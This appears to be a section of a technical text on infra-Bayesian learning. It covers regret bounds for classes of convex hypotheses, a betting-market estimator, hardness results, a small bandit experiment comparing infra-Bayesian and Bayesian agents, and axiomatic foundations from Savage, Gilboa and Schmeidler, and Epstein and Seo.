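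For the coin, suppose the weight of A* may be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The bet is worth at least 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.6025, so the agent bets. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the bet is worth 0.58 in the worst case, so the agent takes the sure payment. The ticket on tails is worth less under A* than under B*, so its worst case is at the highest weight of A*.

Some of the representations from earlier sections are infrapriors too:

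| Weightings | Over single models | Over convex hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| One weighting | Bayesian model averaging | Infra-Bayesian mixture |
| A limited range | Mixtures of A and B with A's weight between 0.1 and 0.9 | General infraprior |
| Every weighting | Sequence-level hull | Union |

An infraprior over A* and B* also reduces to a single credal set. The agent forms the averaged set for each permitted weighting, as before, and takes the union of these sets. If the weight of A* can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of heads on one toss can range from 0.58 to 0.81.

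Updating an infraprior is more complicated than updating a mixture with fixed weights. In a fixed-weight mixture, the payoffs from branches that did not happen add the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent can leave them out once it has updated each hypothesis and adjusted the weights. With an infraprior, Murphy can choose different weights for different actions, so this amount can differ between actions and the agent has to keep track of it.

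The hypotheses COPY and REVERSE HEADS show the difference for an agent that would say "tails" after tails. If the two have equal weights, saying "heads" or "tails" after heads is worth 0.625 either way, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the tails branch. If the weight of COPY can instead be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, saying "heads" after heads is worth at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, while saying "tails" is worth at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60. If the agent looked only at what it could earn after heads, both answers would be worth at least 0.4, and it could not tell which was better. It therefore has to keep a separate record, for each hypothesis, of what it would have earned after tails.

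## Regret bounds for classes of convex hypotheses

An agent with an infra-Bayesian mixture can form a plan and keep to it, but its long-run reward depends on how quickly it learns which of its hypotheses are true. We can measure this with the regret from the first section, which over T rounds is T × V_h minus the policy's expected total reward. V_h, the *maximin value* of hypothesis h, is the most reward per round that any action guarantees. The adversary, or "nature", can base its choices on everything that has happened so far, and the regret is calculated for the choices that hurt the policy most.

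### A guarantee as the benchmark

In the coin game, exponential weights met a stricter standard, the best fixed decision in hindsight. This standard is unattainable in many larger problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites an earlier theorem about robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action leads to a credal set over next states and rewards. For some families of these processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

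A combination lock shows how this can happen. In each episode, the agent presses 0 or 1 twenty times and then receives either 1 or nothing. Its only hypothesis is that the payment could be anything. Suppose the agent actually receives 1 whenever its presses match a fixed secret code. The best policy in hindsight enters the code in every episode. The agent has about a million sequences to try, and each failure eliminates only one, so it needs about half a million episodes on average to find the code.

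Maximin regret avoids the problem because V_h is 0 here. Nature could have withheld the reward whatever the agent pressed, so even an agent that never finds the code has no regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) presents this weaker benchmark as the tradeoff for letting rewards depend on actions in irregular ways.

Adding hypotheses can raise the standard for the agent. If, for each code, it has a hypothesis that this code always opens the lock, then V_h is 1 for the true one of these, and the agent has to search. "Anything may happen" is still true, so several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on the whole class will earn, on average, at least about as much as the highest V_h among the true hypotheses.

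### Mixtures learn every learnable class

The learnability theorem for Bayesian model averaging also holds for convex hypotheses. If a countable class of them is learnable and the agent gives each one a positive weight, then a policy that is optimal for the mixture learns the class. No policy can guarantee more than the benchmark, so maximin regret, like regret in the Bayesian case, is never negative, and the same proof works.

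The theorem leaves open which classes are learnable. One large group consists of *infra-bandits*, in which the credal set depends only on the current action. When there are K actions, the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose h is true, and let x be the action with the highest guaranteed value under h. In every round, x would have earned at least V_h in expectation, however nature was going to respond.
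2. An algorithm called Exp3 adapts exponential weights to an agent that sees only the reward of the action it took. It picks actions at random and gives extra weight to the rewards of actions it rarely picks. Its expected total is at most √(2KT ln K) below that of any fixed action, even if nature adapts to the agent's past choices.
3. Since x would have earned at least T × V_h, the regret of Exp3 under h is at most √(2KT ln K).

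With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 167, or less than 0.02 per round. The algorithm does not use the list of hypotheses, so the bound holds for any number of them. An optimal policy for a mixture of infra-bandits therefore learns them all, provided the list is countable and every weight is positive.

The number of actions can be a problem, however. In the lock example, each sequence of presses counts as an action, so K is about a million. When there are many or infinitely many actions, the agent has to use what the hypotheses have in common.

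### Hypotheses defined by linear equations

Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who chooses the doses of several drugs each month for a patient who may develop symptoms A, B and C. Studies have established how the doses affect the probability of A, apart from one unknown number that varies between patients. Studies have also established how the doses affect the probability of C, given whether A and B are present, again apart from an unknown number. Nobody can predict B, which may depend on the patient's history in some complicated way. A hypothesis fixes the unknown numbers for A and C and leaves the probability of B unspecified. The doctor can then learn how this patient responds while guarding against the worst case for B.

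In the general version, a list of d numbers describes each hypothesis. For each action, the hypothesis allows every distribution whose average outcome satisfies m linear equations. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly and starts again. While the chosen hypothesis fits, the agent earns about what it promised, which is at least the true hypothesis's value as long as the true one is still in the set. When it doesn't fit, the agent learns something. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

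d² × m^(5/6) × (R/σ) × √T

R measures how sensitive the equations are to the choice of action and hypothesis, and σ is the sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. In the doctor's problem, σ is 1 and R is at most 12, so neither makes the regret bound much larger.

The regret can be much lower if the hypotheses are well separated. Suppose that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to take a suboptimal action, its average outcomes for that action differ from those of the true hypothesis by at least g. The regret then grows only as log(T)/g, up to factors that depend on the dimensions and the other parameters.

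The angle matters because equations whose solutions only graze the edge of the outcome space can behave like inequalities, which can be very hard to learn. In Kosoy's example, the agent picks a direction in D-dimensional space, and nature picks a point in a ball that must lie on one side of an unknown plane. The reward is higher the further the point lies in the agent's direction. Nature can answer a bad choice with a point that reveals little about the plane, and the number of directions to try grows quickly with D. As σ approaches zero, the regret grows at least like T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21. So no bound of order √T can hold for all such classes, even though D numbers are enough to describe each hypothesis.

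### A decision-estimation coefficient for sets

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear equations and look for a measure of difficulty that applies to any class H of convex hypotheses. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient from the third section. Let R now be the agent's current estimate, in place of the reference model. The coefficient is then

dec_γ(H, R) = the minimum over p, of the maximum over h in H, of the expected value of V_h − r_R(x) − γ × D(R(x) → h(x))

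Here x is an action drawn from p, and r_R(x) is its expected reward under the estimate. D(R(x) → h(x)) is the squared Hellinger distance from R(x) to the nearest member of h(x), now with a factor of one half. The distance is zero whenever the hypothesis allows the estimate. For example, if the agent estimates a heads probability of 0.9, the distance is zero both for A*, which allows 0.85 to 0.95, and for the hypothesis that anything may happen.

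They then define a "fuzzy" coefficient for a tolerance ε:

dec_ε(H) = the maximum over R, of the minimum over γ > 0, of [max(dec_γ(H, R), 0) + γ × ε²]

The older version for ordinary models includes only hypotheses within distance ε of the estimate. The fuzzy version also includes those further away, but gives them less weight. For example, if a hypothesis is at twice the permitted squared distance, half of its regret counts.

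At each step, the agent forms an estimate, picks actions from the distribution that minimizes the coefficient for that estimate, and discards hypotheses that have accumulated too much error. Its regret is at most

2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

where β limits the estimates' total distance from a true hypothesis and α limits how much they overestimate the reward in total. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

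A small β implies a small α for ordinary models, but not for sets. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its distance from the hypothesis is zero, but it is too high by 0.1 in every round. The agent therefore needs an estimator that controls both errors.

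### A betting market as the estimator

Appel and Kosoy build the estimator as an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who starts with an equal share of half the total wealth. A "pessimist" starts with almost all of the other half and bets that rewards will be lower than the market expects. (A further bettor with a tiny amount of wealth prevents division by zero.) The market sets its probabilities so that total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. When the agent takes action x and sees outcome y, the wealth of hypothesis h's bettor is multiplied by

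√(P(y)/M(y)) + D(M → h(x))

where M is the market's distribution for that action and P is the member of h(x) nearest to M.

Let the hypotheses for the coin again be A* (0.85 to 0.95) and B* (0.4 to 0.6). Suppose the agent takes the sure payment and watches the toss. The reward is certain, so the pessimist neither gains nor loses. With equal wealth on A* and B*, the market probability of heads is 0.735. The nearest probability in A* is 0.85 and the nearest in B* is 0.6.

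| Bettor | Wealth before | Factor after heads | Factor after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0.25 | 1.086 | 0.762 |
| B* | 0.25 | 0.914 | 1.238 |
| Pessimist | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

After heads, A* has 0.271 and B* has 0.229, so the total is still 1. After four heads in a row, A* holds 66% of their combined wealth, and the market's probability of heads has risen to 0.77. A Bayesian comparing coins with biases of exactly 0.85 and 0.6 would give the first 80% weight by then. The market moves more slowly because the factor contains the square root of a probability ratio.

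The wealth shares are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true. Two true hypotheses can both keep their wealth indefinitely. A bettor whose hypothesis allows every outcome always agrees with the market, so its factor is always 1 and its wealth never changes. In the infra-Bayesian update, by contrast, the weight of a vague hypothesis depended heavily on what the agent would have earned on other branches.

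The accuracy bound follows from the limit on wealth. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor's wealth grows in expectation by at least a factor of 1 + D in each round. It starts at 1/(2|H|), where |H| is the number of hypotheses, and can never exceed 1. If the market kept making large errors, the bettor would end up with more than all the wealth. Appel and Kosoy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

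ln(2|H|/δ)

For two hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 6, however long the game lasts. The bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating on ordinary models, so using sets adds little to this error.

The pessimist limits overestimates of the reward in the same way, but less tightly. Over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01, the bound on the total overestimate is about 470, and it grows like √T. For infinite classes, the market can use a finite selection of hypotheses, each slightly enlarged to cover its neighbours.

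### Rates and the remaining gap

For Kosoy's linear problems, the new method gives a regret of about

d × (1/σ + 1) × R × √(mT)

up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on d improves from d² to d, which matches the known rate for ordinary linear bandits.

The second application is to robust decision processes with S states, K actions and H steps per episode, over T episodes. Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of about H√(S³KT), whereas the best earlier bound was about H²(SKT²)^(1/3). Robust processes have only polynomial regret under the maximin benchmark, although the hull of ordinary decision processes can be exponentially hard to learn when the benchmark is the best policy in hindsight (see the third section).

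The improvement may take many episodes to appear. The older bound includes an extra factor of H because it allows larger rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷ × K, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

In the proof for decision processes, the learner replaces each process with a simpler one that recommends one action in each state and step and gives a lower bound on a combination of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The simpler process makes no predictions about the other actions. It is true whenever the original process is true, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original, so the learner never has to learn the full credal sets.

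The theory is less precise for general classes. The table below compares the upper and lower bounds for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink, ignoring the estimator's errors.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds for convex hypotheses are much further apart than those for ordinary models, but they still determine whether a class can be learned at a power-law rate, meaning a regret of order T^q for some q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and a good enough estimator exists, the agent can achieve one.

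### Learning in polynomial time

None of these bounds limits how much computation the agent needs. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for decision processes is not efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak settle the question for a special case of the linear problem, where the actions and the outcomes each form a ball. Their learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret is about √T times a polynomial in the dimensions, 1/σ and the range of rewards. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because this case includes ordinary linear bandits.

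The analysis begins with a simpler learner, which keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. It chooses an action optimistically and repeats it for a block of n rounds. If the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. Each block without an enlargement has a regret of about √n. The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n, and the best choice, n = T^(2/3), makes it about T^(2/3).

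The faster learner checks the average after every round instead of waiting for the end of a block, and it moves on as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with its current estimate. A surprising action then takes up a few rounds instead of a full block. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement in the regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes.

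Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists for them unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, which is the natural shape for the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes.
- The actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces.
- The coefficients of the equations depend on the action in a more complicated way.

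In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. For some other classes, this planning problem is easy but learning is still hard. The results concern problems whose size can grow, so they don't rule out solving a small case like the doctor's by brute force. But the doctor's outcomes form a simplex, so there is no reason to expect the method to scale to patients with many symptoms.

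### A small test of infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with no lasting state and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores the corners of an infradistribution, updates each one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. When the set has only one member, the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

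The main experiment has two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better arm also occasionally pays −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that assign a definite prior probability to the world being risky. One always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

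| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 28.8 | 0.075 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 595.2 | 0.645 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.015 |
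| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.015 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The arms differ by 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing the worse arm 99 times.

A prior of 0.01 on risky worlds is an extreme error when 99% of worlds are risky. The regrets imply that the trap gives a reward of −1000 about once in a hundred pulls, which lowers the arm's expected reward by 10. A Bayesian who had identified the better arm would therefore avoid it if they put the probability of a risky world above 0.04. With equal weights on safe and risky worlds, a Bayesian would be about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, but the experiment doesn't include this comparison.

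In another test, the reward probability can vary in each round from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 on average. The Bayesian agents it beats have priors concentrated on a single corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

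The agent in the trap experiment treats "safe or risky" as a union, so the learnability theorem for mixtures doesn't apply to it. If it put weights on the safe and risky worlds instead, it would be an ordinary Bayesian, because each world is a complete model. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly. Their experiments show that the updates can run on a computer and how much a worst-case rule loses in a safe world. They don't test the algorithms behind the √T bounds, or a problem where the agent learns among several convex hypotheses.

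### Worlds that no complete model describes

The main purpose of convex hypotheses is to provide guarantees when every complete model is wrong. Earlier, we saw that a policy can have low regret on every finite-state model and still take the bad action in every round when the observations follow the square-free numbers. Suppose we add the hypothesis that the observations can be anything, while one action always gives reward 1 and the other always gives reward 0. This hypothesis has maximin value 1, and every observation sequence satisfies it, including the square-free one, so a policy with low regret on the enlarged class must take the good action in nearly every round.

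The "anything" hypothesis also helps against the false promises in Morse code, which could keep an ordinary Bayesian taking the worthless action until round 1,000 and beyond. Under this hypothesis, nature can send the message with certainty and then break the promise. If the hypothesis has weight w, planning to obey lowers the value of the mixture by 1,000 × w. The plan is worthwhile only if the models in which the promise is true have enough weight to make up for this loss. Each further promise that the agent plans to obey adds to the loss. However, an agent with a very small w could still obey for a long time.

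Convex hypotheses are less helpful when the world turns out better than they guarantee. Suppose a sunny day is worth 1 to the agent, a rainy day is worth 0, and touching a hot stove always subtracts 0.1. The agent's only hypothesis is that the weather can be anything. It can guarantee a total of 0 by never touching the stove. But it can also guarantee 0 by touching the stove on the day after each sunny day, since every burn follows a gain of 1. This policy has no regret, even though in a sunny place the agent would keep burning its hand every day after it had learned that the stove is hot.

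One remedy is for the agent to also consider a more specific hypothesis, that each day is sunny with probability at least one half, whatever happened before. The guaranteed value under this hypothesis is 0.5 per day. Touching the stove after every sunny day lowers the guarantee to about 0.45, so the policy now has regret. But if every day is sunny, the agent still gets much more than 0.5 per day, and a regret bound allows it to waste the surplus.

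A defender of the framework could reply that a sensible algorithm wouldn't behave like this. The learners described above follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if that policy did. This reply needs a rule for choosing among optimal policies, because touching the stove after sunshine is technically optimal when the weather can be anything. We could require the policy to remain optimal after every possible history. This would rule out touching the stove after a sunny day, because the agent can guarantee more from then on by leaving it alone.

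This is difficult to turn into a requirement for learning agents. A rich class will include the hypothesis that touching the stove after a sunny day brings more sunshine, and under that hypothesis the strange policy can pass the test. Limiting the class to weather that the agent can't affect would exclude this hypothesis, but also people and other agents who respond to what the agent does. Perhaps an agent with very broad hypotheses has to touch the stove occasionally to find out whether doing so has some benefit elsewhere. That would justify rare experiments, but not touching the stove after every sunny day.

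### Which other decision rules are learnable?

The stove example depends on judging a policy only by its worst case. Vanessa Kosoy has asked which decision rules other than maximin are learnable. A rule is learnable if one policy does nearly as well on every hypothesis as a policy designed for that hypothesis.

For infra-bandits with finitely many actions, the earlier proof answers part of the question. Consider a rule that values a policy at

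c × its lowest expected total + (1 − c) × its highest expected total

where c is between 0 and 1, and both totals range over what nature may do under h. Let B_h be the highest expected reward that h allows for any action in one round. No policy can be worth more than T × [c × V_h + (1 − c) × B_h]. Exp3 comes within √(2KT ln K) of this limit. Its lowest total is close to T × V_h, as before. Its highest total is close to T × B_h, because if nature always picks the most favourable distribution for each action, some fixed action earns B_h in every round.

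All the rules in this family are therefore learnable here, including the fully optimistic rule with c = 0, but their guarantees are very different. An agent with c = 0 is sure to do well only if nature's choices are favorable, while an agent with c = 1 has a guarantee that holds for everything its hypothesis allows.

A rule based on the largest regret in hindsight is also learnable in this setting, because Exp3 competes with every fixed action. But in the combination lock, the rule would require searching for half a million episodes. The proof assumes a manageable number of actions and no lasting state, so learnability remains an open question for the larger problems that motivate convex hypotheses.

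## What each representation assumes about the agent

An agent who knows only "A or B" can use the single credal set, but the other representations require further claims about the world or further numbers. The table lists these requirements for the coin, where heads has a probability of 0.9 under A, 0.5 under B, 0.85 to 0.95 under A*, and 0.4 to 0.6 under B*.

| Representation | What the agent claims is true | What it puts numbers on | What it leaves open | What settles the open part |
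|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | The coin follows A on every toss or B on every toss | The weights of A and B, and every outcome under each | Which model is true | The tosses |
| Hierarchical prior | The coin has one of the biases on the lower level, and related coins share a parameter | The same, plus the shared parameter | The coin's bias and the shared parameter | Tosses of this coin and related ones |
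| Single credal set | The true distribution is in the set | Only the bounds on expected values | Which member is true | The worst case for each plan |
| Infra-Bayesian mixture | At least one of A* and B* is true | The weights of A* and B*, and the bounds under each | Which hypothesis is true, and what happens within it | The tosses for the hypothesis, the worst case for the rest |

An agent that uses model averaging or a hierarchical prior can usually resolve its uncertainty about the coin by watching enough tosses. If the agent uses a single credal set, its decision rule selects a distribution from the set and can select a different one for each plan, so the worst case for a plan is not the agent's belief about the coin. In a mixture of A* and B*, the tosses shift weight between the two but never narrow the range inside A*, because the coin may change from toss to toss.

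### Why weight the hypotheses and then assume the worst?

The main objection to the mixture is that it treats similar kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. Critics argue that if the agent can give A* a probability, it should also be able to give probabilities to the coins that A* allows, and that if it is cautious enough to assume the worst coin, it should also assume the worst hypothesis. Supporters of the framework have four replies.

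One argument for the definitions is that they follow precedent. Learning theorists already use both Bayes regret and the largest regret on any hypothesis, and the infra-Bayesian versions have the same form. But in the ordinary theory, an agent that averages over environments also averages over the outcomes within each one. The precedent therefore supports each half of the definition but gives no reason to combine them.

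Supporters also correctly point out that the weights are optional, since many of their regret bounds hold for every hypothesis separately. Exp3 doesn't use the list of hypotheses at all. But such bounds exist only if the class of hypotheses isn't too rich. In the combination lock example, each extra digit roughly doubles the number of tries the agent needs, so if the code could have any length, no single bound covers every code. The bound has to grow with the length, and weights are one way to specify how fast.

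An agent without exact weights can use an infraprior, which is a credal set of weightings. The agent's regret is the largest Bayes regret under any weighting in the set. If the set contains only one weighting, this is ordinary Bayes regret, and if it contains every weighting, this is the largest regret under any hypothesis. But an infraprior can make value and regret favour different actions. For one toss, the bet has a regret of 0 under A* and 0.2 under B*, while the sure payment has a regret of 0.25 under A* and 0 under B*. If the set contains every weighting, the bet has the smaller maximum regret, but the sure payment has the higher worst-case value.

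| Weight of A* | Value of the bet | Value of the sure payment | Regret of the bet | Regret of the sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With exact weights, the action with the highest value also has the lowest regret. In the other two rows, the sure payment has the higher value and the bet has the lower regret. An agent with an infraprior therefore has to choose between maximizing value and minimizing regret, which lead to the same action for an agent with a mixture.

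The last reply is that Bayes regret measures a natural quantity, how much the agent would gain from being told which hypothesis is true. That is a good reason to use Bayes regret if the agent already values plans by the mixture, but the objection was to valuing plans that way at all. A full answer has to explain where the mixture's weights come from.

### A true but coarser description

Supporters of the mixture accept that the truth probably lies outside the agent's class of hypotheses, but they expect the class to contain a *coarsening* of it, which is a true description that leaves out some detail. For example, if the coin's heads probability drifts between 0.87 and 0.93 with the temperature, in a pattern the agent has never considered, A* is still true of the coin.

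This suggests a source for the weights. The agent starts with a prior over detailed models, perhaps one that favours simple models, which is too large to compute with. It then replaces each model with a coarser hypothesis that it can handle, and gives the hypothesis that model's weight. Suppose there are four detailed models:

| Heads probability | Prior weight | Coarser hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
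| 0.9 on every toss | 0.3 | A* |
| 0.88 on odd tosses, 0.92 on even tosses | 0.2 | A* |
| 0.5 on every toss | 0.4 | B* |
| 0.45 on odd tosses, 0.55 on even tosses | 0.1 | B* |

A* and B* each get a weight of 0.5. A bet on the first toss is worth 0.691 under the detailed prior and 0.625 under the mixture. A plan's value under the mixture is never higher than its value under the detailed prior, because the worst case under a hypothesis is at most the expected payoff under any model that fits it. The agent can therefore use the mixture to get a lower bound on a value it can't calculate exactly. This answers the objection better than the four replies do, since the weights come from the prior and the worst case covers the detail that the agent dropped.

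However, it justifies the worst case as a shortcut for a Bayesian with limited computing power, not as a response to Knightian uncertainty. It also assumes the truth is on the detailed list. If the truth isn't on that list, the agent has to assume directly that some hypothesis in its class is true. This assumption is weaker than realizability but can still be false. For example, if the coin's heads probability is 0.7, neither A* nor B* is true, and the regret bounds don't apply.

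The agent can ensure that its list contains a true hypothesis by adding C*, under which the coin can do anything. But C* guarantees the agent only the sure payment of 0.6 per round, even though the bet is worth 0.7. No finite number of tosses can prove that a narrower hypothesis such as A* is true, since the coin could later leave the range A* allows.

### Weights on hypotheses that overlap

Whenever A* is true, so is C*. In an earlier example, the agent gave A* a weight of 0.6 and C* a weight of 0.4. These weights can't be the probabilities that the hypotheses are true, because C* is certain to be true and so has probability 1.

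The weight of A* could still be the probability of something else, namely that the agent has good evidence for A*. Suppose the coin comes in a box labelled "85–95% heads". There is a 0.6 probability that the factory tested the coin before labelling the box, and a 0.4 probability that somebody picked the label at random. If the factory tested the coin, A* is true. If not, the agent knows nothing about the coin, although the label could be right by luck. The weight of A* is then 0.6, but the probability that A* is true could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

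Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a general theory of weights on sets of outcomes. *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories* (Epstein and Seo, 2015) describes an agent in this theory as confident about the probabilities of certain sets of outcomes and completely ignorant about what happens within each set. A *belief function* gives each event the total weight of the sets contained in it. If the agent values a bet by taking the bet's worst outcome in each set and averaging these by weight, it is using an infra-Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses all have the form "the outcome is in this set".

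The weights could instead be allowances for complexity, not beliefs. Regret under a hypothesis is at most the Bayes regret divided by the hypothesis's weight, so a low weight permits a large regret. A designer might give complicated hypotheses low weights because they take longer to learn, whether or not they are less likely to be true. For the lock, each n-digit code could get a weight of 4⁻ⁿ. A policy's regret is then at most 64 times its Bayes regret if the code has three digits, and at most about a trillion times if it has 20.

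If the weights are allowances, it doesn't matter that several hypotheses can be true at once. But the weights also determine what the agent does before it has learned anything, and a designer who based them on how hard each hypothesis is to learn has no reason to expect a sensible first bet. The allowance interpretation is enough for long-run regret bounds, but early decisions need weights that express beliefs. This is especially important if there are traps, since the first decision may then be the only one that matters.

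### Savage's sure-thing principle

Decision theorists have tried to derive these representations from axioms about preferences. Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* is that if an agent would prefer plan f to plan g after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, then the agent should prefer f to g without knowing whether it happened. Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the principle informally to motivate two of his formal axioms. One of these, P2, requires that if two plans have the same payoffs outside some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared payoffs are. Liu (2017) shows in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle Savage originally intended.

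Ellsberg's urn is a counterexample to P2 as a description of how people choose. Bets on red and on blue both pay nothing if the marble is yellow. If both paid 1 on yellow instead, they would become bets on "not blue" and "not red". According to P2, anyone who prefers red to blue should also prefer "not blue" to "not red", but many people who prefer red to blue prefer "not red" to "not blue".

Savage proved that an agent satisfying P2 and his other axioms maximizes expected utility under a single probability distribution. Such an agent can use model averaging or a hierarchical prior, but not a credal set that affects its choices. An infra-Bayesian agent can violate P2, so its update, unlike Bayes' rule, must include the payoff g on branches that did not happen.

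### Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the axioms for a single credal set. It starts from the independence axiom, which requires that if ticket f is better than ticket g, then a mixture of f and a third ticket h is better than the same mixture of g and h. Payoffs are in units of utility, so an equal mixture of two tickets is worth half of one plus half of the other.

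They object that independence ignores hedging. For an agent whose credal set is B*, a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails are each worth 0.4, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain. The agent is indifferent between the tickets and yet gains by exchanging half of one for half of the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replace independence with two axioms:

- *Certainty independence*: mixing f and g with the same constant payoff doesn't change which is better.
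- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms and some standard ones if and only if it maximizes its lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions. The agent uses the lowest expected utility because of uncertainty aversion. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all plans. Without the convexity requirement it would not be unique, since {A, B} and its convex hull give every plan the same lowest expected utility.

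The theorem doesn't determine whether the set contains the agent's opinions or candidates for the truth, and Gilboa and Schmeidler allow both interpretations. If the set contains candidates for the truth, their axioms support a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems where the prior doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it.

### Epstein and Seo's prior over sets

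Savage's axioms lead to a probability for every event, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's lead to a set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. Epstein and Seo's axioms lead to an intermediate representation, a probability distribution over such sets.

Their main example is a sequence of urns, each with 100 red or blue balls. Suppose an administrator puts the same combination of 80 balls in every urn. The other 20 vary between urns in a way that nobody understands. If half of the 80 balls are red, the probability of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.6 for every urn but may differ from urn to urn. The share of red among the 80 is a *parameter*, a feature that all the urns have in common. Even an agent that knew the parameter would have only a set of distributions for the draws, so Epstein and Seo call its theory incomplete.

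They make three assumptions:

- The agent values bets by the worst case, using a belief function.
- *Exchangeability*: the agent is indifferent between a bet on some of the urns and the same bet on others.
- *Weak orthogonal independence*: if a third bet concerns different urns from the first two, mixing both of them with it doesn't change which is better.

These assumptions hold exactly when there is a probability distribution μ over parameters θ for which

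value of f = the average, over θ drawn from μ, of the lowest expected value of f that θ allows

The agent's preferences determine μ uniquely. De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which each parameter allows only one distribution. The sets here are somewhat larger than A* and B*, because the contents of one urn may depend on those of all the others, while the coin's probability could depend only on earlier tosses.

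When the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, half a ticket on red and half a ticket on blue from the same urn are together worth 0.5. If the tickets are for different urns, they are together worth only 0.4, because the first urn might have few red balls and the second few blue ones. The axioms allow this caution. But suppose the agent knows that either both urns are all red or both are all blue, and assigns no weights to these possibilities. A ticket on red from the first urn and a ticket on blue from the second are each worth 0, while half of each is together worth 0.5. These preferences violate weak orthogonal independence.

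The all-red or all-blue urns are equivalent to the coin with two heads or two tails, so Epstein and Seo's agent must assign probabilities to A and B, while it may leave open how individual draws vary. An infra-Bayesian mixture divides uncertainty in the same way. The theorem shows that this division can follow from coherent preferences. However, an agent that is as ignorant about the parameter as about the individual draws has a good reason to reject the axiom, since it would benefit from hedging between the all-red and all-blue cases. Epstein and Seo mention several rival models in which the agent has a set of priors over the parameter but would know all the probabilities if it knew the parameter.

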